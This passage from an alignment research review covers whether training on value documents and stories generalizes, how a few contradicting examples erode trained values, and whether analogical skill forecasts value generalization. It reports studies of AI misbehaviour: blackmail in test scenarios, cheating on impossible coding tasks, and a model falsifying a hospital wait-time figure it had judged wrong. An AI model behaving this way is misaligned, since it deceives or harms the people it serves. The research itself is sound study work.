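Some of Anthropic's gains came from text that demonstrated no chat behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI follows it. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of both and a little general chat data. In related runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

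OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a much less encouraging result two months earlier. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's older o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no safety training.

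The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them:

- On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the copies came out in the expected order, with the readers of good examples first and the readers of bad examples last. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook that had not served as a source for the documents.
- In ordinary conversations, the readers of good and bad examples mostly did about equally well. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither.
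- In tasks that the models carried out as agents, the three copies had about the same average score.

### Why the two companies got different results

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, which leaves plenty of possible explanations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | The constitution, and stories of Claude or other AIs living up to it | Invented AIs facing a choice between right and wrong |
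| Amount of text | 14 million to over 300 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General chat, and in some runs reinforcement learning on harmful requests | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone, and a broader audit | Multiple choice, conversations, and tasks for agents |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI used as much text as Anthropic's largest set contained. A lack of reasons isn't a good explanation either, because OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative.

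The later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model never saw examples of the behavior they explained. In Li's email test, too, documents without examples had little effect. Reinforcement learning may also weaken the documents' effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning in their shipping business experiment, the advantage of having read about the charter fell from 34% to 8%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, which its documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's was aimed at correct math and code.

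The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose main set deals entirely with AIs in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's documents covered a wide range of situations and discussed the principles that connect them. The prediction about variety implies that documents like Anthropic's should work better. OpenAI's documents worked best on questions that closely resembled them, which also supports this view.

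The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and in OpenAI's experiment the copy trained on text about good AIs did better on it than the copy trained on text about bad ones. OpenAI found little benefit on its other tests, many of which Anthropic didn't run.

Google DeepMind's results fall in between. Example conversations helped Gemini on all four of its safety tests, which included resisting a client with delusions and an auditor who kept changing tactics. Documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the examples, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Models from the early attempts could list the values they had read about but didn't act on them in conversation.

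### Schemas or expectations

The results so far fit the idea that explanations help a model find the pattern its examples share, much as they help people form a schema. They also fit the simpler idea that the text changes the model's predictions about how an AI will behave. Kutasov and colleagues take the second idea seriously, and suspect that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that its good behaviour was tied to the character of Claude.

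Outside the multiple-choice questions, stories about bad AIs mostly didn't make OpenAI's model worse, which suggests that expectations aren't the whole explanation. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, these stories helped more than the ones about good AIs. OpenAI's researchers admit that they have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that both sets of documents made the model more sensitive to the difference between right and wrong behaviour, so that it learned good habits more easily later. If so, the model benefited from having the relevant concept, which is at least similar to learning a schema.

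Anthropic's stories can't show whether models use reasons to interpret examples, because the stories describe the AI's reasons along with its good conduct. The advice can't show this either, since a model that gives thoughtful advice is presumably also a character that doesn't blackmail people. The best evidence that models do use reasons this way is still the cheese experiment, which found six clear interactions out of 12.

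None of the teams tested the more specific prediction that a stated reason does little when the examples are all alike and much more when they vary. Anthropic's honeypots with added reasoning come closest. They all presented similar situations, and training on them worked very well on similar tests but less well than training on the advice when measured by the broader audit. However, the advice differed from the honeypots in too many other ways to attribute its better result to variety. Testing the prediction would require four sets of conversations, two about patients only and two about patients, tenants and pupils, with the reason included in one set of each pair.

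### A few examples that disagree

Explanations would be most useful if they protected a value against mistakes in the examples. Baines and colleagues tested this in their shipping business scenario. They wrote 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favoured the same crew, then gave the models cases where the two conflicted. The effect was strong and matched the cheese result. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

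The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with conflicting cases in which the decision contradicted the documents. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

A sensible learner might do much the same, even though this looks like a collapse. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so they can't help the learner tell which is right. Suppose a model that follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake in one conflicting case out of ten, and a model that pursues profit picks it in nine out of ten. Under Bayes' rule, which the character explanation uses, each conflicting example multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine. Five such examples would outweigh odds of 10,000 to 1 for the charter.

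That defence doesn't cover Li's email test. Nearly all the example conversations in that test clearly supported the spec, and Baines and colleagues reversed the response in 2% of them. Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned acts then rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped, but a few bad examples had a surprisingly large effect given how many good ones there were.

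After the 164 replacements, the shipping model discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. The household model could fail in the same way. Suppose its documents explain the consent rule, but in 20 of its thousand patient conversations a careless rater approved telling an employer about a patient's divorce. Only those 20 distinguish the consent rule from the medical rule, and they support the medical rule. The model might still explain correctly why sharing a confidence requires the speaker's permission, but then send the daughter's message to her father.

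## Whether analogical skill predicts how values generalize

A household model that explains the consent rule correctly and then sends the daughter's message would pass many tests of analogical reasoning. A developer would still like those tests to work as a forecast. They are cheap, whereas finding out how a value spreads means training a model and trying it on hundreds of new cases. Nobody seems to have published the full argument for using them this way, but it would run roughly as follows:

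1. A trained value reaches a new case because that case is like the training cases.
2. The likeness that should count is relational.
3. Models can match cases by their relations.
4. What models can do when asked, they do when acting.
5. There is a way of extending the value that people would endorse.

Therefore, a model's score on tests of analogical skill forecasts how well its values will generalize.

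### Do values spread by likeness?

Premise 1 gets some support from Liu and colleagues' finding that internal similarity partly predicts the side effects of training. An experiment at OpenAI shows how far those effects can spread. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that shared 95% of their training. For the other 5%, one model had more of the usual material, and the other had conversations about health with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating, it scored 0.40 and the first model scored 0.14.

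A conversation about coming off a medicine doesn't look much like a coding task, but the two might share a relation, since in both the model could please someone by pretending to know or do more than it does. The training might also have changed the model's general character, though, so the result is compatible with premise 1 but is only weak evidence for it.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) keeps the training data and test questions the same and varies only the system prompt used during training. The further this prompt takes a model from its default character, the less the trained behaviour spreads beyond that prompt. This held for four behaviours in two models. If this result carries over, training on patient conversations that open with "You are the records system of a clinic" would affect the daughter's case less than training on the same conversations with an ordinary assistant.

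How values generalize also depends on a model's training history. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

Premise 1 is therefore only loosely true. Similarity between cases matters, but it depends on how a particular model represents them, and the role the model is playing also matters. A tester can't measure that similarity by reading two cases side by side.

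### Should relations decide?

Premise 2 has three problems, even though few people would defend surface similarity as a moral guide. First, the consent rule and the power rule are both relational, so a model with perfect analogical skill could extend either one. Second, some morally relevant similarities aren't relations in Gentner's sense. If experiments on pigs are like experiments on people, that is partly because pigs can suffer, which is an attribute. Third, the premise is about which similarity should count, but predicting how a model's values will generalize requires knowing which similarity the model will use.

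### Mapping a case and noticing one

GPT-5.4's near-perfect letter-string scores suggest that the best current models can map relations when they are given both cases. Once every leading model gets nearly everything right on these tests, a developer can't use the scores to predict which of them will extend its values well. The scores may still be informative for smaller models, or for models running with little reasoning effort, because their results vary more.

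In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) and the forum posts that led up to it, Armstrong argues that such scores miss the ability that matters. On this account, people facing a new kind of situation first notice that it doesn't fit their usual concepts, then find the concepts that do apply (or form a new one), and finally weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. Armstrong calls this strong generalization. Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the weighing but bad at the first two steps.

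Values are harder to generalize than facts because they have no ground truth to test against. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and drop vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force, because experiments showed which concepts were useful. An AI that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when it becomes hard to apply. It has to extend the concept to new cases, and no measurement will show whether it did so correctly. For example, people who smile are usually happy, so data from ordinary life may not show whether people value the smile or the happiness.

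The household model would first need to notice that a question about the budget has become a question about something told in confidence. Armstrong points out that new situations come up all the time, so a useful system would have to pick out the ones that are new in a way that affects values. A system would be worth having even if it could only do this and then stop or ask someone.

### The plucked chicken

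Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to refute him. Armstrong disguised this story in a prompt for Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable. In the prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the scientist's definition. Claude is asked who is right.

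Claude sided with the second listener. It mentioned Diogenes and advised the first listener to find a plucked bird instead of grabbing a neighbour, but it didn't consider that he might already be holding one.

Claude retrieved the right source case without a hint, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do, though the definition in the prompt made Diogenes fairly easy to recall. But it didn't use that case to question the description of the new one. Chalmers and colleagues raised this problem about programs that start from someone else's description.

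One prompt shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether people would do better. Many readers would surely take "one of his fellows" to be a person. Someone at the scene would see a chicken, while Claude had only the words. Armstrong concedes that the wording is misleading but replies that this is the point, because future systems will encounter descriptions that are wrong by accident or by design. That worry is reasonable, but a model that treated every description as suspect would be no better. A proper test would therefore use many descriptions, some misleading and some accurate, and compare the model's answers with people's.

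Armstrong claims more broadly that language models remix their training data and lack strong generalization. This is hard to reconcile with the spread from health conversations to coding, or with the finding that training on advice to users improved Claude Sonnet 4's own conduct. Armstrong answers that models pass benchmarks by finding the simplest pattern that works, and that engineers patch each failure with new data until another appears. That could be true of any particular success, but it is difficult to test, and Armstrong admits that both sides can see the evidence as strongly confirming their view.

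The proposal to work on value generalization doesn't depend on this claim. Armstrong thinks the work becomes more urgent if models do learn to generalize strongly, because an AI can know which course people would consider best and still not follow it.

### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith makes the same distinction central in his January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. He separates being good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection (capability) from actually doing it (disposition). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, because an AI that surpasses people at everything will also know how people would extend their ethics to a strange case. But it might not care, so he worries more about disposition. He adds that people may want the capability sooner, in the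 earlier systems that help with safety research.

Carlsmith sees this as part of a wider problem, which is how to get good work from a capable system when nobody can easily check it. Ethics may be especially hard because experiments never show that an ethical view was wrong, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happens. And if the human way of extending moral concepts is one of many possible ways, a model is less likely to learn it from training on other subjects. One of his suggestions is to train on good examples of an agent extending a principle in the middle of a real decision, which he thinks would help more than typical academic papers.

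If he is right, tests of analogical skill mostly measure the part of the problem that general progress will solve anyway.

The gap between judging and acting can be measured in present models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two language models and presented each one to the model being tested in two separate conversations. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires a figure below 30. The first conversation asks which figure Dana should enter, and the second puts the model in Dana's place and has it choose. OLMo-3-7B, a small model, consistently judged that Dana should enter 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

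In 19% of the scenarios that tempted this model at all, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. The rate was 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation. Part of the gap between judgment and action arose because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once. The difference between the two rates is borderline statistically significant. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, puts the effect of temptation at about five percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

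Three of the five models in the study had no detectable gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had one, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same starting weights, did not. So whether a model acts on its judgment seems to depend on its later training, and testing only what the model can work out wouldn't reveal this difference.

Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought both affected models closer to their own judgment. But it mainly made models respect written rules. In scenarios where following a rule would harm someone who wasn't present, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B still moved towards following the rule. If the household model had a written rule to answer any agent of the person who pays the bills, reasoning first might make it more likely to send the daughter's message.

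The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as agents. The models in Reblitz-Richardson's study only picked a letter from a short list, so the results may understate the problem for a model that has a folder of messages and a budget to finish. The scenarios also state the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model would notice the moral question on its own. Premise 4 is the weakest of the five because it can fail in either of these ways.

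### Is there an extension people would endorse?

Suppose an AI has to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People with different values will disagree, and Carlsmith adds that even one set of values might support different verdicts, depending on how someone refines its concepts. Even if no way of refining them is objectively correct, people may want an AI to refine them as they would, and they may not be able to explain how that is. Carlsmith therefore thinks that teaching an AI to extend moral concepts may be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, though he leaves open whose culture that should be.

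It matters more that an AI judges manipulation correctly. An advanced AI might predict people's reactions far better than a teacher can predict a pupil's or an advertiser a customer's. It would constantly have to judge what counts as manipulation in situations that human customs never had to cover. It couldn't always ask people, because the situation might be too complex to explain or there might be no time. The AI might also know that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no, so asking would mean choosing how to influence them. The order effects in the trolley experiments are a mild version of this.

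Carlsmith also argues that the stakes of such questions are limited. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline, so someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive. People get moral questions wrong every day, and he thinks such mistakes threaten humanity's future only when they put the world on a wrong path more or less permanently.

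The match with human values doesn't have to be exact either. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI systems to image classifiers, which sort pictures somewhat differently from people and fall for trick images that wouldn't fool a person, but are often reliable enough to use. He thinks current models' good behaviour already carries over fairly well to new situations, and that people should learn from these successes as well as from the failures.

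Premise 5 is therefore good enough for many cases. For example, nearly everyone would want the model to refuse a landlord who asks for a tenant's diagnosis. But people may disagree about how the model should respond when the daughter's agent asks for one of her father's messages, and then nobody can say whether a forecast of "good" generalization came true.

### Does one test of generalization predict another?

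The conclusion also assumes that success on one kind of unfamiliar case predicts success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the simpler task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on a small number of examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training.

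A model that gets better at the familiar dataset tends to get better at the others too, so the researchers removed that effect. Let *s*(*t*) be the score on the familiar dataset at point *t* in training, and let *f*_A(*s*(*t*)) be the score on unfamiliar test A that usually goes with it. The unexplained part of the score on A is

*e*_A(*t*) = *s*_A(*t*) − *f*_A(*s*(*t*)).

Suppose a model that scores 80% on the familiar dataset usually scores 70% on test A and 60% on test B. If at some point it scores 75% and 55% instead, the unexplained parts are *e*_A = +5 and *e*_B = −5. Boglioni and colleagues calculated the correlation between *e*_A and *e*_B over all of training, for every pair of tests.

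The results showed no general pattern. Scores on the same two tests could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model averaged 86% on one unfamiliar dataset and 50%, the level of guessing, on another.

The study used old models and a single task. It also tracked how scores rose and fell during one model's training, while a developer choosing between models wants to know whether the one that does best on one test will also do best on another. Results from studies that compare models conflict. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared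 OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.11, with the largest factor accounting for 28% of the variation.

Test design could explain much of this difference. Petrova and Burden used one set of scenarios and had one model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade all the responses. The OpenAI team combined tests from many sources, and its models may differ less from one another than models from nine developers do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice test of analogy might therefore agree with a multiple-choice test of ethics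 just because both are multiple choice.

General capability is another possible source of agreement. Petrova and Burden's factor correlates at 0.72 with an index of capability. But the relation depends on which models are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment scores was −0.45 for 21 models but only −0.16 for an expanded set of 40. Similarly capable models from different developers differed in safety, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's result for Llama and Tulu. If analogical skill rises with capability, as seems likely, it could appear to predict good values in one group of models but not in another.

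### Other ways to forecast

Analogical skill also has competitors. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a trained trait appears in new domains is related in a regular way to its rate in the others. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. The relation is then close to a straight line:

*z*(rate in the new domain) = *a* + *b* × *z*(rate in the training domain).

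With made-up values of *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, a trait that appears in 84% of responses in the training domain would appear in 50% in the new one. Raising the first rate to 98% would raise the second to 85%. The line can be useful without a theory of similarity, but researchers would first have to fit it to trained models.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of training by examining the data beforehand. In one test, fine-tuning produced an unintended behaviour at a rate of 63.4%. Checking the data for keywords or for related meanings predicted a rate of zero. The paper's method predicted 23.2%, which is much too low but would have served as a warning.

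A developer could also ask the model how training would change it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), three models predicted whether training them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They got the direction right 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64%. For one of the three, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.23. This may be the closest existing test of the argument, since judging how two traits are related is partly an analogical task. Skill at that task seems to help only a little in predicting what training will do.

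### An experiment

A direct test would start with about 30 models from several developers, including pairs that share starting weights. Before any further training, researchers would measure how well each model maps one story onto another when given both, how often it brings up a relevant case that nobody mentioned, and how capable it is in general. None of these stories should involve secrets.

They would then fine-tune two copies of every model on the patient conversations, one with consent as the stated reason and the other with power, so that they know which extension they meant to teach. Each copy needs several training runs, because single runs can differ by chance. The test requests would separate surface similarity from relations:

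| | Relations like the employer's request | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar on the surface** | A landlord asks for a tenant's diagnosis | A specialist asks for the diagnosis with the patient's consent |
| **Different on the surface** | The father's agent asks for the daughter's message | The father's agent asks what the electricity cost |

Let *W* be the share of attempts in which a model withholds the information. Its relational score is

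*V* = *W*(daughter's message) − *W*(specialist's request).

A model scores close to 1 if it judges requests by relations, close to −1 if it judges them by surface similarity, and 0 if it refuses every request or none. A further request, in which the daughter's agent asks for her father's message, would show whether the copies learned the reasons they were given.

Every request should come in two forms, as in Reblitz-Richardson's study. In one, the model reads about a household assistant and judges what the assistant should do. In the other, the model is the assistant and comes across the message while finishing the budget. Separate groups of people would judge the same requests in different orders, and the researchers would drop any request the groups disagree on.

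The last step is to see whether analogical skill predicts the change in *V* that training produced, once capability is taken into account:

change in *V* = *a* + *b* × (analogical skill) + *c* × (capability) + error.

The argument implies that *b* is positive, and that including analogical skill improves forecasts for models the researchers left out when they fitted the equation. With 30 models, even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the experiment could miss a weak link. If the forecast fails, the other results could help to locate the fault:

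| Result | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|
| Training makes models withhold the electricity bill as well | 1, that values spread by likeness |
| People reject verdicts that follow the relations | 2, that relations should count |
| Models can't match the stories even when they have both | 3, that models can map relations |
| Models judge that the assistant should keep the message private, then send it | 4, that models do what they can do |
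| People's verdicts depend on the order of the requests | 5, that there is an extension people would endorse |

A positive *b* would not show whether analogical skill causes values to generalize well. To test this, researchers could take copies of one model and train half of them on analogies and half on an equal amount of arithmetic, before training all of them on the patient conversations. If analogical skill is the cause, the copies trained on analogies should protect the daughter's message more often than the copies trained on arithmetic.
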